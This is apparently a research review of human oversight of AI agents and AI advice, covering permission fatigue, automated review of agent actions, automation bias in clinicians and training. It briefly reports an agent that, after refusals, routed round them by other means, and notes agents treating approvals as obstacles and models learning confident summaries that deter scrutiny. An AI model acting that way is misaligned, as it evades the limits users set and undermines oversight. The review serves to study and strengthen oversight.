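Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners, one of whom said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests." They then surveyed 115 practitioners, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time.

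People may review permission requests less carefully than they think. Claude Code users approve 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably harmless, so this rate does not prove that users are careless. To test how people respond to a harmful request, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 testers for a coding study and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

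The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers protecting their own work might do better. But the decline within sessions is harder to explain by low stakes, which were just as low at the start. This decline is the most direct evidence here of approval fatigue, though testers who reached 50 requests may have differed from those who finished sooner.

Users agree on some permissions enough that a deployer can set them once for everyone. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 62% of respondents said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% would never let it act as the computer's administrator. These are good candidates for deny rules. Nearly all respondents (98%) were more willing to grant read-only access, which a deployer can allow for folders that contain nothing confidential. Deletion is less clear-cut, since 69% were less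 likely to permit it but only 23% ruled it out.

Refusing a request may also achieve less than the user expects. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the limits they had tried to set. A rule that protects the data or folder itself is therefore better than refusing one particular command.

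Wang and colleagues point out that every click on "always allow" widens an agent's access, and that the products they examined have no principled way to narrow it again. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. A deployer can forbid that mode in its central settings and regularly clear saved permissions.

### Rules that users write for themselves

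Letting users write their own rules seems likely to keep them in control without constant interruptions. Yan tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions. The assigned task required 11 of them, and the other 7 went beyond it, such as reading bank transactions to help with a trip budget or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

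One group of 34 people decided whether to allow each action. For a second group of 44, a model allowed 8 actions and referred the other 10 to the participants, including all 7 that went too far. The remaining 35 people first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

People who wrote rules blocked 40% of the actions that went too far, compared with 60% in the group that decided on everything and 54% in the group with a model's help. The 20-point difference was statistically reliable, but the 14-point difference was not after correction for multiple comparisons. Rules reduced the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but they did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing them.

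People set 114 of 140 rules to "ask", which left those decisions until the agent made a request. They then approved 133 of the 199 requests that went too far (67%), while the group that decided on every action approved only 40% of such requests. The experiment can't show why the rates differ, partly because people with rules saw only the requests they had chosen to see.

Going beyond the task is not always harmful, and some participants may have been glad of the $12 travel insurance. But participants also contradicted themselves, approving 24 of the 56 requests to go beyond the task that matched an earlier example to which they themselves had answered "never".

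"Ask" can be a sensible choice for someone who does not know what is coming. Every request for private information in the simulated day was excessive, so "never" would not have blocked any legitimate request, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. A deployer is better placed to make such rules because it can study logs of what its agents have requested across many users. But it should be careful about treating past approvals as preferences. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline. Yan suggests that the system propose a narrow rule, such as allowing messages to one familiar recipient, and require the user to confirm it, which avoids part of this problem.

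### How many requests should reach a person

Suppose a company's agents take 400 actions a day, 4 of them harmful. If the agents ask for approval for all 400 and reviewers catch 20% of the harmful ones, the reviewers stop 0.8 harmful actions a day. If the agents ask about only 40 actions, including 3 of the harmful ones, and reviewers catch 70% of those 3, they stop 2.1 a day. Reviewing 400 requests at ten seconds each takes 67 minutes, and in the same time reviewers could spend 100 seconds on each of 40.

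As with alerts, asking people to approve fewer actions helps only if the extra care they take prevents more harm than the unreviewed actions cause. The table shows when asking for approval of every action becomes better, changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Asking about everything is better if |
|---|---|
| Reviewers catch 20% when asked about everything | they catch more than 52.5% |
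| Reviewers catch 70% of the harmful actions among the 40 | they catch less than 26.7% |
| The 40 include 3 harmful actions | they include only 1 |
| All harmful actions are equally serious | the one left out is more than 7.5 times as serious as each of the others |

The last row matters most when a single action could destroy a live system. A deny rule is the best protection in that case, because asking for approval of every action would still fail to catch the destructive one 80% of the time.

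The 70% catch rate may be optimistic. At the rates from Anthropic's experiment, reviewers would stop about 0.5 harmful actions a day if they reviewed 40 requests, and about 0.3 if they reviewed 400 in one session. Fewer requests would still be better, but most harmful actions would get through either way. In Yan's experiment, people who saw 10 requests were no better at blocking than people who saw 18, although 18 may be too few to tire anyone. Reducing the number of requests may keep reviewers' performance from declining without making them good at catching harmful actions.

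*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates the same trade-off with 125 agent actions. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes until it reaches its capacity, a set number of reviews. Each further review lowers its accuracy by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the system asked for approval of every action, and 42% when it asked for approval of 64% of actions. This result illustrates the argument but is not evidence about people, because Turan assumed the decline in accuracy.

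Choosing the 40 actions also requires judgement. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions while playing three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The three agreed moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The "pragmatic" reviewer considered 87 actions safe and the "cautious" one only 45. Human reviewers might agree more or less, so a deployer should have several of its own staff label a sample of real actions before it decides which ones need approval.

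### Automated review

Anthropic's auto mode replaces most approvals with a second model that reviews the agent's actions. Anthropic released it as a preview in March 2026 and to all users in July (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026), then made it the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans in August. A small company that had never chosen a setting therefore got a different form of oversight, which is a reason to set the mode centrally.

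Reading files and editing them inside the project need no review, and the user's narrower allow rules still apply. The second model checks other actions, such as shell commands and changes outside the project. It first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about anything it flagged. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot affect its decision. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user for approval.

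In Anthropic's first tests, auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from the company's own staff. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. If both measured rates held for the company with 400 actions a day, auto mode would stop about 3.3 of the 4 harmful actions and wrongly block one or two harmless ones.

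Anthropic later gave auto mode the same dangerous commands as the 1,053 testers, and it blocked 89% of them. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed only 6 that testers had refused. Adding a human check to auto mode would therefore have raised the share caught by just over half a percentage point. Anthropic sells the product and designed the comparison. Testers with more at stake might have narrowed the gap, but closing it would take a very large change in behaviour.

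In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the second model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, a user might have asked the agent to tidy up some work without meaning it to overwrite the history. Wang and colleagues argue that no model can resolve such cases reliably, because the prompt lacks information about what the user wants. They also warn that an attacker who can manipulate the agent may be able to manipulate the model that checks it.

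OpenAI offers a similar arrangement for Codex. According to *Auto-review*, a separate agent decides on requests to cross the sandbox boundary, while the sandbox stays the same. OpenAI separates the roles because an agent trained to finish a task is under pressure to treat an approval as another obstacle. Because the sandbox stays in place, a mistaken approval has limited effect on the agent's other actions.

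### Approving plans and finished work

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its individual requests. This does not show that they catch more errors, because users may reject a safe plan because they want a different design. But a plan lets users say what they want, information that automated review lacks.

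An agent can still depart from an approved plan, so the deployer's rules have to apply to each action. For long tasks, it also makes sense for the agent to stop for approval at intermediate points, before later work builds on an early mistake.

A deployer can instead have someone review a whole batch of finished work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well this works with 36 people who could program in Python. The participants used a coding agent that sometimes produced a defect that the supplied checks missed. They fixed the defect in only 28 of the 71 tasks where this happened. In 79% of the tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

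They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of that difference is repair time, but it suggests that deployers cannot rely on a quick look at the end instead of checks along the way. Reviewers need time, their own tests and a way to undo the entire batch.

### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". An overseer needs to know what the agent is doing, judge it critically and understand the underlying task. But agents produce more than people can follow, and routine approvals encourage quick, habitual decisions. People who delegate the task also get less practice at it, so Bainbridge's ironies of automation apply to agents too.

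They add that tired users could also make the agents worse. If developers train a system on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, the system may learn to write confident summaries that discourage scrutiny. This mechanism is possible, but they do not demonstrate it in a deployed agent.

One objection the paper answers is that the effects are modest and people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people must authorise as a plan unfolds. They also think agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. The evidence on adaptation is mixed. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier work had turned out. So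 people can improve, at least over one session with feedback, but ordinary approvals rarely provide feedback. Programming skill made a detectable difference in that study but experience with agents did not, which supports the concern about losing skill.

Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but they reply that explanations can be wrong or can anchor people's judgement, and that using them takes the same attention that oversight wears down. Better tools also cannot fix long shifts or an unqualified reviewer. The survey by Salerno and colleagues supports this reply, as 42% of respondents sometimes skipped or cut short their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

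The third objection is that better-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. One reply is that this relies on future advances, while laws and safety frameworks require oversight now. Training on human preferences does not remove the need for oversight either, since people often prefer fluent and agreeable output that makes them less sceptical. That preference is a good reason not to treat approval rates as proof of safety, but a weaker argument against automated checks that a deployer tests on known harmful actions.

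Mitchell and colleagues want to preserve human judgement by adding effort at important moments, for example through cognitive forcing, whereas Anthropic wants to remove most approval requests. Their positions overlap, because Mitchell and colleagues also recommend machine checks where no judgement is necessary, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The evidence favours automated review for routine approvals, because a person who approves nearly everything provides little protection and the requests use up attention that more serious decisions need.

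However, automated review does not solve the problem of unprepared overseers. Someone who hasn't looked at an agent's work in a week may be given one minute to approve a change to a live database. The deployer should give that decision to a person who knows the database, show them exactly what will change and whether they can reverse it, and have the agent wait while they check.

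## Presenting advice so that people catch errors and accept correct answers

The way a deployer presents AI advice affects how readily people accept it, whether it is right or wrong. Many people who receive such advice have less information to check it against than someone approving a database change, who can look at the database. They see a recommendation, perhaps with a percentage or a paragraph of reasons, and the same scan or file that the system used.

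Over-reliance and under-reliance are separate errors, and a display that reduces one can easily increase the other. Suppose a system gives correct advice in 900 of 1,000 cases. With a plain display, reviewers keep 95% of the correct advice and catch 30% of the errors, so they overturn 45 right answers and let 70 wrong ones through. The deployer then adds a prominent warning that the system makes mistakes. Reviewers now keep only 90% of the correct advice but catch 50% of the errors, so they overturn 90 right answers and let 50 wrong ones through. The warning lowers joint accuracy from 88.5% to 86%, but it is still an improvement if letting an error through does more than 2.25 times as much harm as overturning a right answer.

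A display that helped people tell good advice from bad would reduce both errors. Few of the designs that researchers have tested do this.

### How far wrong advice can mislead specialists

In the 2023 study *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The radiologists rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

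| Radiologists | Accuracy when the suggestion was correct | Accuracy when it was wrong | Over all 40 mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 71% |

The last column is the average of the other two, weighted by the number of mammograms. The suggestions were right 70% of the time, so only the most experienced group did as well as someone who accepted every suggestion. Experience made a large difference when the suggestion was wrong but almost none when it was correct. The most experienced radiologists were still 37 points less accurate when the suggestion was wrong, so a deployer can't rely on seniority alone to catch errors. The inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion that was too high on the scale, which in practice could send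 a healthy woman for needless tests.

These figures compare mammograms with correct suggestions to mammograms with wrong ones, so they do not show how many of the errors the radiologists would have made unaided. The run of 10 correct suggestions may also have encouraged trust, although a good system would also encourage trust in real use.

### When to show the advice

People can anchor on advice they see before examining the evidence themselves. A radiologist who has just read "probably benign" may look for signs that confirm it and then stop looking. Cognitive forcing should weaken this effect because people have to examine the evidence to record their own answer before they see the system's.

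Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found support for this in an online experiment with 199 people. To cut the carbohydrates in photographed meals, participants chose which ingredient to replace and what to replace it with. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the simpler displays, its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. In the three forcing designs, participants either answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for it, or clicked a button to see it.

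When the AI was wrong, participants identified the right ingredient 27% of the time with forcing and 8% with the simpler displays. Participants with no AI identified it 49% of the time in the same meals, so forcing removed only part of the harm from wrong advice. The three forcing designs did not differ detectably.

Forcing also made no detectable difference to accuracy across all the meals. Participants were right 57% of the time with it and 56% without it, compared with 42% when they had no AI. These averages imply that when the AI was right, participants did slightly worse with forcing (about 67%) than without it (about 72%). Forcing seems to have replaced some over-reliance with some under-reliance, which is worthwhile if accepting wrong advice does more harm than rejecting correct advice.

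The benefit also varied between people. On the full task, which required both the right ingredient and the best substitute, people who enjoy effortful thinking improved from 2% to 11% when the AI was wrong. The others went from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, November 2026) reports a trial that found no benefit from having people answer before they see the AI's answer. The researchers asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's answer first. The other half gave their own answer, then saw the AI's and could revise. All participants were told that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but the researchers made its accuracy fall during the trial. It was right on 90% of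 the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, those who answered before seeing the AI's answer scored 52%, and those who saw it first scored 65%. With 24 people in each group, this gap could be due to chance, but it is no evidence that answering first helped. There were only two possible answers and the AI's was always wrong, so anyone who answered first and then switched to the AI's answer gave up a correct one.

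Only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned the decline unprompted, and 18 reported it when the researchers asked whether the system had changed. Participants who answered first gave initial answers that stayed about equally accurate throughout, but they lost confidence in those answers, and did so before they lost trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the system.

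The trial has several limits. Of the participants, 38% were final-year students and 46% had no professional experience, though experience did not affect the results. Participants judged isolated recordings in a laboratory, without a patient to examine. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness could have contributed to the decline, although initial answers stayed stable, which makes this less likely. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, so the wrong advice may not have been the only cause of the poor results. Real malfunctions may be less regular and harder to notice than a steady fall to zero.

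The two experiments may have produced different results because they gave people different ways to check the AI's answer. The meal display listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so a participant who had already noticed rice on the plate could see that it was missing from the list. A participant who heard a heart murmur and then saw "normal" could only replay the recording. Neither study tested this explanation. If it is right, giving a first answer helps mainly when people can check why the AI's answer differs. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing methods also failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations.

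Answering first can also make people stick to their own answer. In the first of three experiments in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 students solved visual puzzles before seeing an AI's answers. When the AI disagreed, they adopted its answer 82% of the time if they had been least confident in their own and 36% if most confident. Relying on confidence in this way is sensible only if it matches accuracy.

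A deployer that has people answer first could also ask anyone who changes their answer to name the evidence that changed it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents read mammograms, then reassessed them with AI. Some changed their rating because the AI pointed out something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, trust was the main reason. Having to explain a change would make people look at the image again, but it also takes time. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much interruption can add to mental load and worsen performance, so it would make sense to require an explanation only when someone changes their answer.

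### Whether to show how confident the system is

People can use a system's confidence figure to decide which cases to check more closely. According to the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each output as one way to reduce automation bias. This works only if the figure tends to be lower when the system is wrong.

Cohen and colleagues found that the best way to present AI advice depends on the system and the task. They gave 100 students ten hard visual puzzles, with AI answers that were right 60% of the time. Students who also saw the AI's probability for each option corrected 37.5% of its errors, compared with 16.2% for students who saw a written explanation, though this difference could be due to chance. Another 80 students answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Those who saw probabilities were right 47.0% of the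 time, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the AI's answer.

On the puzzles, the AI often spread its probabilities across several options, which let students see that it was unsure. On the LSAT questions, ChatGPT-5 often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. A deployer can check for this problem before launch by testing the system on local cases and comparing its confidence in its right and wrong answers. If the confidence levels are similar, people are better off not seeing them.

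Software may also make better use of probabilities than people do. Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate the puzzle answers would have been if software had accepted the AI's answer whenever its first choice was much more probable than its second, and otherwise kept the student's answer. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with the 60.5% the same students achieved. The calculation used only existing answers, so the rule might do less well on other puzzles.

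A simpler cue helped physicians in a randomised trial. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically serious errors. All the physicians had been trained to use AI, but such training had not protected physicians from wrong advice in an earlier trial. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each case, a confidence rating with a coloured traffic light.

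The group with the cue scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The score measured the quality of the physicians' reasoning, including the evidence for and against each diagnosis and their proposed next steps, so the difference does not mean that 7.6% more diagnoses were correct.

According to the trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, a trial register, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation. The light was red if their average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

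For this to help, the three models had to rate flawed recommendations lower than sound ones, because a green light on a dangerous error would have been worse than no light. The light also had to differ from case to case, because a general warning doesn't show a physician which recommendation to check. The physicians also had to know enough medicine to find a better answer once the light made them suspicious. A deployer whose staff lack that knowledge would need to give them someone to ask.

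The size of the gain may not carry over to ordinary work. Half the recommendations were wrong, far more than a deployer should tolerate, so there were unusually many errors to catch. The researchers had inserted the errors, and models may detect these more easily than their own. The gain is also an average over right and wrong recommendations, and the physicians received both parts of the cue together, so it is unclear which part helped.

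Displaying a general accuracy figure is risky because people may keep it in mind even while the system is failing, as participants in the heart-sound trial did with the 96% figure. A deployer that shows such a figure should base it on recent local results and remove it as soon as its own checks show a decline.

### What explanation to give

An explanation can help people find the flaw in a wrong answer. But Buçinca and colleagues argue that people seldom examine each explanation, and may take its presence as a sign that the system is competent. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, concludes that explanations may make a system more acceptable to users but are often not enough to improve their decisions. Both highly technical and overly simple explanations could strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals.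 Putting more effort into checking did reduce over-reliance.

The effort of checking seems to matter a great deal. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A reader can easily check an explanation that points to one sentence in a contract, but a radiologist told only that a scan "shows features consistent with pneumonia" has to read the whole scan again.

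Cohen and colleagues found a similar contrast between their two tasks. On the LSAT questions, students who read an AI-written explanation were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the AI's answer. They accepted more of its correct answers (89.2% vs. 62.5%) and corrected more of its errors (47.5% vs. 27.5%), though they still left more than half of the errors uncorrected. Few displays reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance, as this one did. Students who read the AI's explanations also outperformed the AI alone, which was right 60% of the time. Those who read explanations by human experts were right 55.5% of the time.

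In the visual puzzles, adding an explanation to the AI's answer did not make students more accurate than the answer alone. A likely reason is that they had to translate a written account of a pattern back into shapes, whereas in the other task they could compare a written argument with a written question. But the two tasks used different AI models, whose explanations may have differed in quality. The participants were university students, so professionals working in their own field might respond differently.

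The form of the explanation also affects accuracy. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists were given 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked unaided. The others received GPT-4's advice as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the unaided group. The single diagnosis added 5.0 points and the list 2.5, but either gain could be due to chance.

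Radiologists followed wrong advice most often when GPT-4 gave them a list of possible diagnoses, even though doctors routinely compare several. When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, radiologists who saw the list followed it 63% to 80% of the time, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was correct, compared with about 25% to 31% for the other two formats. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so people stop thinking of diagnoses that are not on it.

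Step-by-step reasoning was therefore much better than the list at preserving independent judgement, but hardly better than a single diagnosis. Some of its advantage came from GPT-4's own accuracy, which was 80% when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a single diagnosis. The step-by-step format still did better after the researchers controlled for whether GPT-4's output was correct, but they found no significant benefit when they looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. GPT-4 alone also outperformed every group of radiologists, so no format met the stricter test of helping radiologists beat the system.

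Deployers should not choose between displays by asking users which one they prefer. In the first puzzle experiment, students became more confident but no more accurate after reading or seeing an explanation. The radiologists in Spitzer's study considered the formats about equally helpful. In the meal experiment, the more people liked or trusted the AI, the worse they tended to do when it was wrong.

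### Whether to add a second opinion

If two systems answer separately, a reviewer who sees them disagree knows that at least one is wrong. This warning is less useful the more often they make the same mistakes. Suppose two systems each get 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases wrong. If their errors are independent, the second system will disagree with 90 of the first one's errors and share the other 10. It will also disagree with 90 of the first system's correct answers, so the first system will be right in half of the disagreements.

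Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between two AI models' errors. At that correlation, the second system would disagree with only 36 of the first system's 100 errors and share the other 64. They also found a correlation of 0.41 between a person's errors and a model's. At that correlation, a person as accurate as the systems would disagree with 53 of the 100 errors. The study's test items were unusually hard for models, so these numbers only illustrate the effect.

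In the used-car experiment, people caught fewer errors when two assessments agreed, so a second opinion is more useful as a reason to look again than as reassurance. Showing it only when it disagrees would not entirely solve this, since reviewers would soon learn to take its absence as a sign that nothing is wrong.

The traffic-light trial comes closest to testing second opinions from AI, since three models rated each recommendation. But one of them was GPT-5.1, which is a weak check on advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Deployers would do better to choose a second system that uses different evidence. For example, a blood test can reveal an error that two models would both make when reading the same scan.

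### Good advice that people do not use

Most of the designs above aim to make people more sceptical, which doesn't help when people don't use a tool at all. The TRICORDER trial gave some UK general practices a stethoscope with AI software to detect heart failure, irregular heart rhythms and valve disease. Medcalf reports in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* that 205 practices with more than 1.5 million registered patients took part, some with the stethoscope and some without.

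Practices with the stethoscope did not diagnose more heart failure. According to the statistics blog StatsChat (2026), their rate of diagnosis was 0.94 times that of the other practices, with a plausible range of 0.86 to 1.02. Even the top of that range would be an increase of only 2%.

Many doctors had used the stethoscope inconsistently. It added steps to a consultation and did not connect well with patients' electronic records, and in some practices its use declined over time. Patients examined with it were nearly twice as likely to be newly diagnosed with heart failure as patients who were not. This is weak evidence that wider use would have helped, because the trial's protocol, *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, let clinicians decide when to use it, and they would naturally have used it when a patient already seemed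 to have heart trouble.

The trial raises a concern about one of the forcing designs, which makes people click a button to get advice. This may reduce over-reliance in a short online experiment, where clicking takes almost no effort, but people in a busy clinic may stop asking. If the deployer wants doctors to see advice for every patient, the system should run automatically and put its result in the record that the doctor already has open.

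People can also receive advice without being persuaded by it. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026) examined a dangerous narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. Five cardiologists at one US hospital each read 200 heart ultrasounds twice, once with AI assistance and once without. The AI flagged all 100 severe cases and 18 of the 50 moderate ones.

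The cardiologists identified 79.4% of the severe cases unaided and 83.8% when the AI correctly flagged every one, a gain that could be due to chance. No cardiologist consistently accepted the AI's advice. Most of the errors occurred in "low-gradient" cases, where the pressure difference across the valve is lower than doctors expect in severe disease. The cardiologists recognised 66.4% of these unaided and 71.7% with the AI. An experienced cardiologist may assume that a flag on such a case is wrong because it contradicts a familiar sign.

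Accepting every flag would have caught all the severe cases, but it would also have caused 18 false alarms among the 100 patients without severe disease. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what follows a flag, because a false alarm that leads to a further test does much less harm than one that leads to an operation. The AI did improve the cardiologists' decisions about whom to refer for further investigation. It may therefore help to let people respond to a flag with "investigate further", rather than making them either accept a diagnosis they doubt or dismiss it.

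The cardiologists also took 24% less time with the AI, so a deployer that measured only speed would have judged it a success. The system's maker sponsored the study, employs one of the researchers and has paid consulting fees to two others. The study included only five cardiologists, so one who was unusually stubborn or receptive could have changed the result considerably.

Physicians also leave good advice unused when diagnosing from written cases. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which physicians scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. These physicians were already making too little use of a strong system, so more warnings about AI errors would have been the wrong remedy.

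### Choosing a design for the task

Before choosing a display, a deployer should find out whether its staff more often accept wrong advice or reject correct advice, and which error does more harm. It can test two displays on the same past cases, with different staff using each, and compare how often each group accepts correct advice and catches errors.

The table gives starting points for such a trial. Most of the evidence for them comes from short experiments on a few tasks, and some suggestions are inferences that nobody has tested directly.

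| Task | When to show advice | What to show | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging an image or sound with little else to check, such as a mammogram | After a recorded first answer, if there is time | Confidence, if it is lower for wrong answers in local tests; a further test or second reader for disagreements | People abandon correct first answers |
| Checking a written argument, such as whether a claim meets the rules | With the file open beside it | Step-by-step reasons that point to particular passages | Fluent reasons for a wrong answer |
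| Open-ended diagnosis | After the person has noted their own ideas | One answer with its reasoning, not a bare ranked list | People consider only what the system names |
| Finding a dangerous condition that experts often miss | Automatically, in the record they already use | The measurements behind the flag and an easy way to order a further test | Experts dismiss flags that contradict a familiar sign |
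| Routine decisions where the system is more accurate than people | As the default answer, with doubtful cases sent to a person | The reason a case is doubtful | People overturn correct answers |

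## Training operators before they use the system

Even with a good display, the operator still has to notice when a recommendation is wrong and work out what would be right. Training can teach operators about the system, such as which data it uses and where it tends to fail. It can also give them practice in detecting the system's errors and in doing the task without it.

People can have any of these without the others. A nurse may know that a sepsis model misses 40% of cases but never have examined a patient it missed. A claims reviewer may sense that a recommendation is odd but be unable to decide the claim from the file because they have always worked with the system. A lecture is the cheapest way to teach knowledge, and attendance records are easy to show to a regulator, so a deployer may be tempted to offer no other training.

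### Physicians with 20 hours of AI training

Before their traffic-light trial, Qazi and colleagues tested how well AI-trained physicians cope with wrong advice, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 physicians, all from Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training on what large language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. In the summer of 2025 they had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual reference sources. Half the physicians got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

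Physicians who received unaltered advice scored 84.9% for the quality of their reasoning, and those who received partly wrong advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with partly wrong advice.

The 14-point loss is an average over six cases, and in three of them both groups received sound advice. If the errors did no harm in those three, the loss on the cases with flawed advice was about 28 points. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. If the participants who didn't consult it were unaffected, those who did lost about 40 points on the cases with flawed advice.

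These physicians were still vulnerable after 20 hours of training. The trial can't show whether the training helped, because it compared wrong advice with right advice only among trained physicians. Measuring the training's effect would require the same comparison among untrained physicians. If they lost 25 points, the training would have prevented almost half of the harm. If they also lost 14, it would have achieved nothing. If they lost 8, it would have made matters worse, perhaps by making physicians overconfident in their ability to spot errors.

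Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raised another objection in a reply to the trial, which is that wrong information from any source may have this effect. A physician who reads a colleague's mistaken note may also reason less well afterwards, and the trial had no group that received the same errors from a human source. If this is right, patients are no better off, but training should teach people to check all advice, whether it comes from a person or an AI system.

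Two experiments comparing human and AI advisers reached different results, so the objection remains open. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students discuss reasoning questions with an adviser. Language models persuaded the students 83% of the time and human advisers 65%, though the models may simply have argued better. In an aircraft-recognition task described by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) in *What is Human in Judgment?*, people changed their answers about as often in response to a human analyst as to an AI.

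### What trainees learn from a system that fails

Parasuraman and Manzey base their claim that training cannot prevent automation bias on a review of earlier experiments. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports the bias in novices and experts, and in individuals and teams. It also concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency, which appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. But Manzey's research group in Berlin had already found a kind of training that reduced some of these errors.

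The Berlin experiments used a simulated spacecraft whose life-support system automatically keeps oxygen, pressure and other cabin conditions within set limits until a part such as a valve or sensor breaks. An automated aid then raises an alarm, diagnoses the fault and recommends a repair. The operator can check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which stays visible for only ten seconds. Meanwhile, the operator has to record a reading every minute and respond to a symbol that appears at random. Checking therefore takes attention away from other work, as it does in most jobs.

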